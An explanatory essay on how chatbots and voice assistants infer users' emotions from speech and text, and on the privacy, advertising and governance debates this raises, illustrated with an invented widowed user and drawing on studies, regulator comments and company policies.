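# Privacy risks of emotion inference in conversational agents: identification, advertising and the governance of emotional data

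## How conversational agents infer emotion and what they record

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a user in speech or text. The term covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and AI companions such as Replika, which people use mainly for company. These agents can estimate a user's emotional state from signals such as the sound of their voice or the words they use. Researchers call this emotion inference, or affect recognition.

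Emotional data means what a person expresses about their feelings, together with any emotional label a system derives from it. It raises particular privacy problems because a voice that conveys a feeling can also identify the speaker, and a company that depends on advertising has a reason to want to know when a customer is feeling low. Emotion inference can also be useful, because a chatbot that ignores distress will answer a desperate message like a routine query. People disagree about whether to forbid emotion inference or allow it under conditions, and the disagreement depends partly on technical facts about what data the system takes in, what it outputs and what it stores.

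Ruth, an invented user, is 61, and her husband died three weeks ago. On Thursday evening she asks the voice assistant in her kitchen to cancel Saturday's table for two. She speaks slowly, in a flat voice. Around eleven that night she types to a chatbot on her phone.

### From sound to an emotion label

Speech emotion recognition (SER) uses software to classify emotion from recorded speech. A microphone measures air pressure, typically 16,000 times a second for speech, and the device stores the measurements as a waveform, which is a series of numbers. Ruth's four-second request becomes 64,000 numbers. No single number indicates mood, so the software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. Ruth's request yields about 400 of them.

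In older designs, engineers choose which paralinguistic features to measure in each window. These are properties of how something is said, such as pitch (how fast the vocal folds open and close), loudness, pace and pauses. The software then reduces 400 windows to a few summary figures, such as average pitch, the range between high and low, and the share of silence. Ruth's figures would show a narrow pitch range, low volume and long gaps. They do not capture her words, so she could be cancelling dinner or reading out a phone number.

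In newer designs, a neural network learns what to measure in speech. Developers first train it on a large amount of unlabelled speech, often by hiding parts of each recording and adjusting the network until it predicts them well. The trained network can then turn any recording into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that represents a piece of speech or text. No engineer chooses what each number stands for, and usually nobody knows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one such model, emotion2vec, to check a chatbot voice that the researchers had set up to sound engaging, and found that it sounded happier than a neutral one.

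Features and embeddings both end up in a classifier, which developers have trained on recordings that already carry emotion labels, from actors told what to perform or from listeners who wrote down what they heard. The classifier gives every emotion on its list a raw score z, and a standard formula converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose Ruth's recording gets 2.0 for sadness, 1.2 for neutral, −0.5 for anger and −1.0 for happiness. The formula turns these into about 0.63, 0.28, 0.05 and 0.03, and the system outputs "sadness, 0.63".

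That number is sadness's share of the total among four labels that a developer chose in advance, not a measure of how sad Ruth is. Tiredness was not one of the labels, so if Ruth were merely exhausted, the system would still have to assign her voice one of the four.

### Categories and scales

Someone has to choose the list of emotion labels, and psychologists disagree about the right one. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) outlines the main positions. Some psychologists sort emotions into a few basic categories that branch into more specific ones, so that optimism is a kind of joy. Others place every emotional state on continuous scales, usually valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Psychologists have also long argued about whether basic emotions look the same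 in every culture.

Ruth's request might score −0.6 for valence and −0.5 for arousal on scales from −1 to 1. A furious customer could have the same valence with an arousal of 0.8. Scales capture degree well and never force a choice between sadness and neutral. But they can fail to separate different emotions, since a bored voice and a bereaved one may have nearly the same coordinates.

The choice matters for privacy because a company that stores "grief" instead of two coordinates holds something close to a fact about Ruth's life, rather than a rough reading of a moment. If the label is wrong, the company holds false information about her. Fine-grained labels are also harder to get right. In a test by Okawa and colleagues, Llama 405B, a large language model from Meta, picked the exact word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time, but got the broad family right 87.1% of the time. Another model had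 written the test scenarios.

### From words to an emotion label

A language model can infer emotion without a special component for it, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Okawa and colleagues took a description of a situation, added the phrase "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to 135 emotion words. The result, like the output of a speech classifier, is a set of labels, each with a score.

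They then asked how the labels relate to one another. Over 5,000 situations, they multiplied the probabilities of each pair of emotion words and added up the products, which gives a number C_ab for how often the model offers emotions a and b in similar contexts. Emotion a counts as a special case of b when

C_ab / Σ_i C_ai > t and C_ab / Σ_i C_ib < C_ab / Σ_i C_ai

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. In words: b turns up often when a does, and a turns up less reliably when b does. Optimism falls under joy by this rule, because "joy" is usually a likely answer where "optimism" is, and the reverse holds less often. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced no meaningful tree of emotions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters produced steadily richer ones, with groupings that resemble those psychologists have drawn up. So the capacity comes along with general language ability,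 and a company that deploys a large model has it whether or not anyone asked for an emotion feature.

The more practical method is to prompt a language model to classify the conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 such prompts, each serving as a classifier. Five cover the whole conversation and test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty test for narrower cues, such as a user sharing personal problems or seeking comfort, or the chatbot using a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. To save computation, a narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned yes.

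That night Ruth writes, "I keep laying two places at dinner. I can't ring my sister about it again." She names no emotion, but a classifier of this kind would very likely mark loneliness and vulnerability, and then "sharing problems" and "seeking support".

Long conversations cause trouble for this method. If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, then the more Ruth writes, the likelier a false alarm becomes. Phang and colleagues tried a correction. With N messages, m of them flagged, and a standard conversation length of K, they score the conversation as

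1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to pick K messages out of N. This is the chance that a random sample of K messages includes at least one flagged message. With K set at 10, a single flag among 40 messages counts as 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat and left the overall pattern alone, and most of the published results do without it.

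A message can reveal more when it is read with the messages before it. A chatbot's model receives the earlier turns of a conversation along with the newest one, and Phang and colleagues likewise gave their message-level classifiers the preceding messages as context. When Ruth asks for a soup recipe for one person on Friday morning, her messages from Thursday night show that the request comes from a widow who has begun to cook for herself. If a chatbot has a memory feature that carries information between conversations, the relevant history can go back months.

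A voice chatbot's design determines which signals in a user's speech reach the language model. At the time of Phang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had two voice modes. Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech and passed the text to a language model, so the model did not receive pauses or tone. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in the audio directly. Both modes sent the user's voice to the service, and a user could hardly be expected to know the difference between them.

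### The recording, the label and the use

A chatbot that replies gently to Ruth has in some sense inferred her emotional state, but it may not have recorded a label for it. Inferring an emotion is separate from storing it, and a service may hold several kinds of data about her.

*Privacy in Speech and Language Technology* (Fischer-Hübner, Klakow and colleagues), the record of a 2022 seminar of engineers and lawyers, distinguishes input data, inferred data and metadata. The person provides input data, while the application or a human annotator creates inferred data without the person's participation. Metadata includes time stamps and location. A company may later use all this to adapt a reply, write a note into the chatbot's memory, build a profile or select an advertisement.

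| What Ruth does | Raw record | What a system could infer | Possible later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the kitchen assistant to cancel a table for two | Audio, transcript, time, device | Sadness, 0.63; low valence and arousal; the same speaker as last week; probably a woman over 50 | A softer reply; a voice profile |
| Types to the chatbot at eleven at night | Text, time, account | Loneliness; a search for support; a recent death; strain with her sister | A suggestion of bereavement support; a note in memory |
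| Asks for a soup recipe for one | Text, time, account | Little from the message alone; with the history, that she now lives alone | Smaller portions; a profile entry; an advertisement |

Whether a particular product does any of this depends on its design and its maker's policies. A protection that covers one column can leave the others exposed. If a company deletes Ruth's audio but keeps the label "sadness", it still holds emotional data about her. Deleting only the label offers little more protection, since anyone with access to the recording can run a newer classifier on it later.

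Contextual advertising selects an advertisement based on the current conversation, such as one for soup bowls next to the soup recipe, while behavioural advertising uses a profile built up over time. Unsolicited advertising is advertising the user did not ask for, here prompted by what the user said or seemed to feel. An example is an offer of funeral insurance after Ruth's message about the dinner table.

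### Why a voice gives away more than a mood

Ruth's four seconds of audio can carry information about her identity, sex, age and health as well as her sadness, because a microphone cannot record emotion separately. Sound from the vocal folds passes through the throat and mouth, whose size and shape differ from person to person and give each voice its resonances. Those resonances help a machine recognize a speaker, and they also vary with sex and age. Emotion affects the same parts of the body through breathing and muscle tension, and illness affects them too. Slow speech with long pauses can come from grief, but also from depression, a sedative or Parkinson's disease.

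Speech can reveal traits such as age, gender, ethnic origin, personality, health and socio-economic status, according to a tutorial by the speech researcher Emmanuel Vincent that Fischer-Hübner and colleagues summarize. Vincent adds that metadata or automatic speaker recognition can link all of these traits to a named person. Two risks are attribute inference, which means deriving a trait such as sex, age or health from data collected for another purpose, and re-identification, which means linking data stripped of names back to a particular person.

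This entanglement is hard to reconcile with a basic rule of data protection, that an organization should collect no more than its purpose requires. The restaurant booking requires only a few words, but the assistant takes in the whole voice signal to get them. The legal scholars at the seminar made the same complaint about text, where typing patterns are collected along with the message. A service can also take in data about people who never used it. Ruth's sister is now part of a chat log, and if she had been talking in the kitchen, her voice would be part of the recording too. European Union law gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone, and a single recording can contain material for both.

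Voice anonymization alters recorded speech to make the speaker harder to recognize while preserving chosen content. Engineers commonly measure the resulting privacy with the equal error rate (EER). A speaker-matching system can accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. The EER is the error rate at the setting where the two rates are equal. A higher EER means better privacy. At 50%, the system does no better than chance, while near zero it recognizes almost everyone.

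### How often people bring their feelings to chatbots

The largest measurement so far comes from OpenAI, working with the MIT Media Lab. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers about 36 million times over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. (In OpenAI's own copy of the study, the number of conversations is over 4 million in the abstract and over 3 million in the text.) They compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and collected 4,076 survey responses from the two groups.

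Emotional use was rare and very unevenly spread. Among roughly 6,000 power users, mostly English speakers, the majority almost never triggered most classifiers, often doing so in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* likewise calls emotional engagement a rare use of the product. But even a rare use could involve many people, since ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, and 1% of them would be 4 million.

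In a randomized trial from the same project, Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The 981 who finished were on average slightly less lonely at the end, but those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the average change may partly reflect the season. Participants who were lonelier at the start also showed more emotional cues in their chats. This result matters more for privacy, because it means a service gathers emotional data disproportionately from people who are not doing well.

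In a separate sample of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, people who typed expressed more emotion and disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke. Phang and colleagues think that people seeking emotional contact choose voice when the choice is theirs. Fang and colleagues add that typing is more private than talking aloud, particularly in public. If they are right, Ruth may reveal more when she types on her phone than when she talks aloud in her kitchen.

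Newer figures vary widely, mostly because they count different things, but the share of conversations that are emotional remains small. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude were emotional. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations sought personal guidance, but that category also includes career and money questions.

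Counting people gives much larger numbers, since someone who confides in a chatbot twice a year still counts as a user. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). British figures are higher. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 people used AI for emotional purposes within a year, though only 4% did so daily. In Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users said they used language models for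 personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions. The highest figure came from the broadest question, in a survey for the French privacy regulator covered by Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

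Some of the information users share with conversational agents is recorded nowhere else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with AI, and 39% of those users said they occasionally tell it things they would not tell other people.

The OpenAI and MIT study inferred emotion on a very large scale. No person read the platform conversations for it. The classifiers worked on transcripts of voice chats and returned only categories, and the study kept none of the text. It kept the labels, tied to internal user identifiers, so the researchers could follow individuals over time. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a given classifier, to see whether that person's emotional use was rising or falling. Phang and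 colleagues report that they linked the identifiers to survey answers and to no other metadata. Participants in the trial had explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data. For the platform users, the paper refers to OpenAI's user data usage policy.

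## The case for forbidding or strictly limiting emotion inference

People who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's data policy, but critics of emotion inference doubt that this means they have agreed to have their feelings classified. The critics differ on the remedy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wants emotion recognition banned "in all contexts". *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, by Kat Roemmich and Nazanin Andalibi, asks only that the law treat emotional information as sensitive and that organizations infer as little of it as they can. *Emotional privacy*, by the philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2026), defends a moral right that weightier interests can override. Anthropic has ruled out using what people confide for advertising inside Claude, but has not objected to inference itself.

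### Agreeing to talk and agreeing to be read

People control their words better than their tone. When Ruth asked the assistant to cancel the table for two, she didn't choose to sound flat. By asking, she agreed at most to have the booking cancelled. On this view, a service needs separate permission to infer her mood, because she never chose to express it.

She also can't agree to an inference she has never heard of. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 UK adults. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that voice recordings can reveal information about physical and mental health, and 42.5% had never considered that speech data could reveal personal information. More people probably realize that a voice reveals mood, since everyone has heard sadness in a friend's voice, but far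 fewer may realize that a machine could log it.

A company could respond by asking users for permission to estimate their mood from their voice. The UK survey gives this approach some support, because participants who had watched a short explanatory video were only moderately worried. Kröger and colleagues attribute this largely to people not knowing how others could misuse the data. EPIC argues that consent means little where people cannot refuse. European law requires consent to be free, informed and specific, and a pupil can hardly change schools to escape a classroom monitor. EPIC's argument is strong for schools and offices but weaker for Ruth, who can switch to another assistant or ring the restaurant herself.

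Roemmich and Andalibi's survey suggests that people's consent to emotion inference might not resolve the objections to it. They wrote 56 short scenarios in which an employer or a healthcare provider inferred people's emotions, varying the kind of input (image or video, and speech or text) and using 14 purposes, such as diagnosis or preventing harm. Every scenario assumed that the data stayed confidential and the person had consented. One sample of 300 US adults matched the national population by sex, age and race. Another, of 385, consisted of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness.

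Judgments were generally unfavourable in both samples. They varied with respondents' trust in the institution and with how sensitive they considered emotional information, so the answers partly reflect feelings about employers and hospitals. Respondents were not rating chatbots they had chosen themselves, and opinions about imagined scenarios can differ from what people accept in practice. Still, respondents disliked many of these uses even when told to assume the two protections that companies usually offer.

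A bigger problem with the argument from involuntary expression is that it also condemns ordinary listening. Ruth's sister would hear the grief within a sentence, and Ruth wouldn't have chosen to reveal it to her either. Prégent accepts this point. If every unwilled disclosure violated privacy, friends and colleagues would violate it all day, so she counts what people learn from blushes, slips or unusual perceptiveness as an acceptable loss of privacy. Anyone who objects to a machine inferring Ruth's grief therefore has to explain how that differs from her sister hearing it.

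### Harm from wrong labels and from right ones

EPIC argues that emotion recognition damages privacy and autonomy whether or not it works. Its examples of errors come mostly from schools and workplaces. Some US schools installed microphones to detect aggression, and when the news organization ProPublica analysed one such detector in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. The manufacturer had trained it in a Dutch pub district. A false alarm can send a security guard after a child who has only coughed. EPIC also cites research in which systems linked Black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when the expressions were identical.

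An accurate label can also do harm. Some workplace systems alert a supervisor when an employee seems to be in a bad state. If the alert is correct, the employee may have to explain a depression or a divorce that they had kept private at work. Data collected for one purpose also gets used for others. EPIC describes schools that monitored students with the stated aim of preventing self-harm, tracked their searches about sexual orientation, and ended up outing them to their parents. Some of the harm occurs before any label exists. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of students said that monitoring kept them from sharing their honest thoughts.

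However, EPIC's case relies heavily on the claim that emotion inference is inaccurate, which fits poorly with its privacy argument, because a system that cannot detect sadness cannot expose it. EPIC calls the detection of emotion from outward signs "likely impossible", but its main evidence is a review of more than 1,000 studies on whether facial movements match particular emotions, which has little bearing on inference from words. When Ruth writes that she keeps laying two places at dinner, a reader can guess how she feels without seeing her face.

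EPIC can reply that an employer may act on a label without checking whether it is true, so someone can still lose a job because of a bad detector. This is a good reply, but it objects to how people use the inference rather than to the inference itself. A regulator could forbid dismissals based on mood scores and still allow the inference. The best case for limiting inference is probably the drift that EPIC describes, because a company that has stored a label may later misuse it in ways that existing rules don't cover.

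### Knowing when someone is low

Roemmich and Andalibi define emotional privacy as having control over information about one's emotions and being protected from others using those emotions to manipulate one's behavior. The timing of an offer is as much a concern as its content. A seller who knows that Ruth is lonely at eleven at night can wait until then to make an offer, and she would have no way of telling that the seller chose the hour for that reason.

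Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, makes a related argument about incentives. It says that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and an assistant without advertising would look into stress, habits and surroundings. An assistant funded by advertising also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something, and the user may be unable to tell whether that influenced the answer.

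Anthropic also objects to keeping advertisements in a separate box, because the company would gain from longer and more frequent conversations, and the most useful conversation may be a short one. It concedes that advertising users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but rejects it too, arguing that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

Anthropic still refused advertising in autumn 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising tier and no sponsored answers in the documents that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Its revenue came from subscriptions and usage fees for its models. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* also reports that the company rules out advertisements, but suggests that the share sale and its large financial commitments could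 test the policy. Anthropic has left open the possibility of a change, promising to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision, and it grants that other companies might reasonably decide differently. Refusing advertising is also easier for a company that sells mainly to businesses and paying subscribers.

The incentive argument is incomplete as a case against emotion inference, because a company can study what people confide without selling advertisements. Anthropic analyses Claude conversations, using a method it describes as private and anonymous, and reports that an appreciable portion are sensitive or deeply personal. If the danger is manipulation by advertisers, the obvious remedy is to restrict emotional advertising, and a ban on inference would be much broader. The argument also leaves open the empirical question of how far emotional targeting changes what people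 buy.

A chatbot's maker can have a motive to manipulate users even without advertisers. A subscription business earns more when customers stay, and a lonely customer who has grown attached to a chatbot is likely to stay. Someone worried about manipulation could reasonably want limits on how the maker uses Ruth's loneliness, whether or not anyone else pays for access to her.

### Choosing what to show

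Prégent tries to explain how a machine reading someone's emotions differs from a sister doing so. For the sake of argument, she assumes an emotion reader that works in real time, has no bias and is perfectly accurate in every culture. She argues that it would still wrong people by taking away what she calls expressive discretion, the ability to manage how readable one's feelings are to others.

People have this ability even if they sometimes fail, as when they try to look calm and friends notice that they aren't. They can usually still try, and other people's uncertainty about what they feel leaves them some room. Prégent thinks much of social life depends on that room, because it lets people present themselves as they see fit, keep their different roles apart, and perform public gestures such as apologies. Her proposed right is violated when a person can no longer use their expressions to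 manage what others learn about their feelings.

One of her cases is Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, who arrives at work composed. The hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", locks her authority to sign orders and books her a debrief. Her colleagues now see her calm as a front. In another case, a minister apologizes on television for a killing while viewers' phones rate her remorse at 10%, and commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons. Both readings are correct, but Marie can no longer be a surgeon at work and a divorcing parent elsewhere, and the apology no longer calms anyone.

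Prégent addresses a well-known objection to arguments of this type, which the philosopher Jesper Ryberg first made about security cameras. If a neighbour may watch the street from her window, Ryberg asked, how is a camera different in itself? Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold answered that the state has coercive power and can keep recordings, but Ryberg was not persuaded that these facts make the camera a violation of privacy. Prégent expects the same objection to arguments against emotion readers, since people have always read one another's faces and voices.

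Prégent answers that people and machines read emotion differently. A human listener reads Ruth's voice as part of an exchange. The sister can ask what is wrong, accept that Ruth is only tired, or tactfully pretend not to have noticed. The machine diagnoses Ruth without her participation. Prégent adds that many small improvements can produce a new kind of thing, as when mobile phones gained features until they became pocket computers that also made calls. Constant access to a fully reliable emotion reader would likewise create a new practice.

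The argument is weakest on where that change happens. Prégent assumes that her perfect device has passed the threshold "by definition", and she admits that people can rarely say when a technology crosses one. Her answer to Ryberg therefore covers a machine nobody has built, and leaves unclear how to judge one that returns "sadness, 0.63". Marie's case does suggest that weaker technology could have some of the same effects. Marie's colleagues respond to a notice on a screen, and would presumably do the same if it were wrong, provided they trusted the monitor.

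Prégent's account fits private chatbots less well, because all of its scenarios have onlookers. When Ruth types alone at night, she has nobody to keep up appearances for, and she may want the chatbot to detect how she feels. Her discretion suffers mainly if the emotion label reaches people she wants to appear composed for, such as an employer or her family.

Prégent also argues that consent has limits. Marie may agree to let the hospital monitor her as a surgeon, but it cannot do so without also monitoring her as a parent in a custody dispute. Other people also depend on the shared uncertainty, so one person's consent isn't enough to give it up. This can sound paternalistic toward someone who wants an emotion tracker for their own use. Another of her characters, Alfred, wears one to manage stress, and during dinner it reveals his desire for a friend's spouse on his phone. Prégent proposes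 only that the device should keep its readings in private charts that he can open when he wants to. She also accepts consent in brief encounters that don't revolve around emotional exchange, such as airport screening.

### What a ban would take away

The EU AI Act restricts emotion recognition at work and in education but exempts medical and safety uses. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, EPIC asked for no exemptions, or very narrow ones if the regulator insisted. It argued that less intrusive measures can serve the same purposes. Limits on driving hours and sensors that detect swerving can address drowsy driving, for example, and extra counsellors would help unhappy pupils more than cameras would.

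Emotion inference does not always have an easy substitute. Prégent mentions residents in dementia care who can no longer reliably put pain or fear into words, and a system that detects their rising distress could bring help sooner. The vignette survey also gives reason to question a total ban, because respondents distinguished between purposes. At work, they judged safety, group-level mental health support and better mental health resources more favourably, and medical diagnosis less favourably. In healthcare, they judged all but one purpose more negatively, even though most served the ordinary goals of care. The sample of minority groups had stronger privacy concerns than the general sample but was also more positive about purposes that could improve support and access to care, and a ban would prevent people in these groups from making that trade-off themselves.

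A ban on emotion inference is also hard to define for conversational agents. EPIC counts text and audio analysis as emotion recognition, and it wants the European prohibition to cover any system that has the effect of inferring emotion, whatever its maker calls it, because one company claimed that its coaching software fell outside the law since it merely checked facial expressions. But large language models infer emotion whether or not their makers want them to. If the ban applied in all contexts, a test based on effects could forbid a chatbot from responding gently to Ruth's message about the dinner table.

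Roemmich and Andalibi's proposal, inference minimization, handles this better. It extends the rule against collecting more data than a purpose requires to cover inferred data. A chatbot could take Ruth's grief into account when replying to her, but its maker could not then write "recently widowed, lonely at night" into a profile. However, someone has to define the purpose, and a company that defines it as "personalization" could justify inferring almost anything.

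## The case for allowing emotion inference under safeguards

Defenders of emotion inference can accept a rule against inferring more than a purpose requires, because they think some purposes justify inferring emotions. They argue that a chatbot has to detect distress to answer well, that advertising funds access for users who can't pay, and that engineers can keep the useful part of a signal and discard the rest. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

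### Noticing distress

Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot on Thursday that she sees no point in the weekend, and on Saturday she asks about the dose of her husband's leftover sleeping tablets. The second message looks like a routine question about medicine on its own, but a chatbot that takes Thursday's message into account should answer it differently.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature for such cases. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases that spanned several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on the default model at the time. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

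Many users are in danger, though they are a small share of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. Professional help is often scarce. *Between Help and Harm* notes that nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

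The best evidence that crisis detection speeds up help comes from Cerebral, a US provider of online mental health care. Its patients message their care teams about everything from appointments to suicidal thoughts, and replies used to take more than nine hours on average. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector Cerebral built. It searched each message for 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, then passed matching messages to a statistical model that estimated the probability of a crisis.

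The team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. With those costs, a message deserves a flag whenever

20p > 1 − p, that is, p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048

so even a 5% chance of a crisis is enough. Crisis specialists then read every flagged message. In October 2022 the system screened 102,471 messages and caught about 97.5% of the crises. The typical wait before a specialist had assessed a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. About a third of the flags were false.

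This is a large improvement, but the nine-hour comparison comes from the company's internal analysis. The study had no control group and did not measure whether patients fared better. The detector also inferred very little, since it looked for a narrow class of urgent messages, in the patients' own words, for the people already responsible for their care.

Tone may convey information that words leave out. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) points out that urgency in a voice can change the right response to the same sentence. On calls to a real crisis hotline, *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) found that neither a prompted language model nor measurements of sound alone graded severity well. The researchers got better results by adding vocal cues to the transcript as text for a language model to use.

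Some health researchers want to go further and monitor mood continuously. *Affective Intelligent Systems in Healthcare* (Schiaffino Morales, de Luca Reis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 170 studies, about two thirds of them on recognizing stress or emotion. Researchers hope wearable devices will let clinicians follow a patient's emotional state remotely and adjust treatment early.

OpenAI concedes that false alarms are unavoidable when detecting rare events. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a classifier that was right about 99% of those with such signs and 99% of those without would catch 495 of the 500 genuine cases and wrongly flag 9,995 others. These mistakes do little harm if a flag only makes the next answer gentler, but much more if the company stores the flag or notifies someone. OpenAI has announced alerts to a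 person the user chooses, and parents already receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

A model can also recognize a crisis and still fail to help. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the cases where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out a step the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. The best model did so in 15.9%. The University of Michigan School of Information argues more broadly that emotion AI often worsens the problems its advocates say it solves. The argument from usefulness would fail if people in distress did no better when software detected their distress. Nobody has shown that for crisis detection, but the Cerebral study doesn't rule it out.

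### Paying for free use

Running a chatbot costs money, and many people can't or won't pay for one. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended advertising in January 2026 by saying that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). A ban on advertising might leave people who can't afford a subscription with a worse chatbot or none.

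OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles before the launch. Advertising should support the company's mission of broad access. It must not influence answers. Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them user data. Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for advertisements, and OpenAI promises always to offer a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid tier. The company also says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. That claim directly addresses Anthropic's worry about incentives, although outsiders can't easily check it.

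The first test of advertisements in ChatGPT covered adults in the United States on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. OpenAI placed labelled advertisements below the answers and barred them from appearing near health, mental health or politics. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users could opt out if they accepted fewer daily messages, so they could protect their privacy without paying. In March the company reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that dismissal rates were low, but it did not publish the figures.

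The advertising industry's defence is more cautious. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots* (2026), Jason Snyder, privacy counsel at the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for advertising technology companies, calls OpenAI's commitments constructive but early. He concedes that labels don't settle how a company may use conversations, which he compares to emails. Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to personalize advertisements, and California law treats the contents of a person's messages as sensitive. However, that rule doesn't apply when the business is the intended recipient, as a chatbot company arguably is.

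Snyder accepts contextual advertising as fairly familiar. He worries more about a lasting profile built from what someone wrote. He wants companies to use the least specific signal that works and not to turn sensitive conversations into permanent targeting categories. He also finds gaps in the existing safeguards. In screenshots from May 2026, a link explaining personalization appeared under a Volkswagen advertisement but not under one for Hilton. OpenAI's policy excludes "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", and Snyder thinks both terms need clearer definitions.

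Those exclusions create a problem for both sides, because a system can keep advertisements away from emotionally reliant users only if it can recognize them. The advertising system would have to consult Thursday night's conversation to keep grocery advertisements away from Ruth's soup recipe, and a privacy advocate would want to deny it that kind of access.

The argument from access supports advertising more than it supports emotional advertising. In OpenAI's example, a person researching recipes sees an advertisement for a meal kit, which requires knowing the topic but not the person's mood. A defender of emotional targeting would have to show that advertising based on topics alone can't fund free use. The case for advertising would itself fail if payments shaped the answers, since Snyder makes independence from advertisers the principle on which the others rest. It would also be seriously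 weakened if advertisements regularly reached people in the states that the policy excludes.

### Keeping the useful part of the signal

Ruth's kitchen assistant could convert her speech to text on the device and send out only the words needed to cancel the table. The restaurant would still get the cancellation without the company ever receiving her voice. Engineers who favour permitted use generalize from examples like this and treat excess data as a fault that better design can fix.

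Some helpful functions need little personal data. MIT Technology Review describes a wearable device that suggests a rest when it detects high levels of a stress hormone, without assessing the user's private thoughts. For uses that need more data, Schiaffino Morales and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, and federated learning, which trains a shared model while the raw data stays where it was collected.

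They also report that few studies put these ideas into practice. In their review, 57% of recent publications did not adequately address data security or ethical risks. This doesn't show that the methods fail, but methods such as encryption can't protect patients unless they are used.

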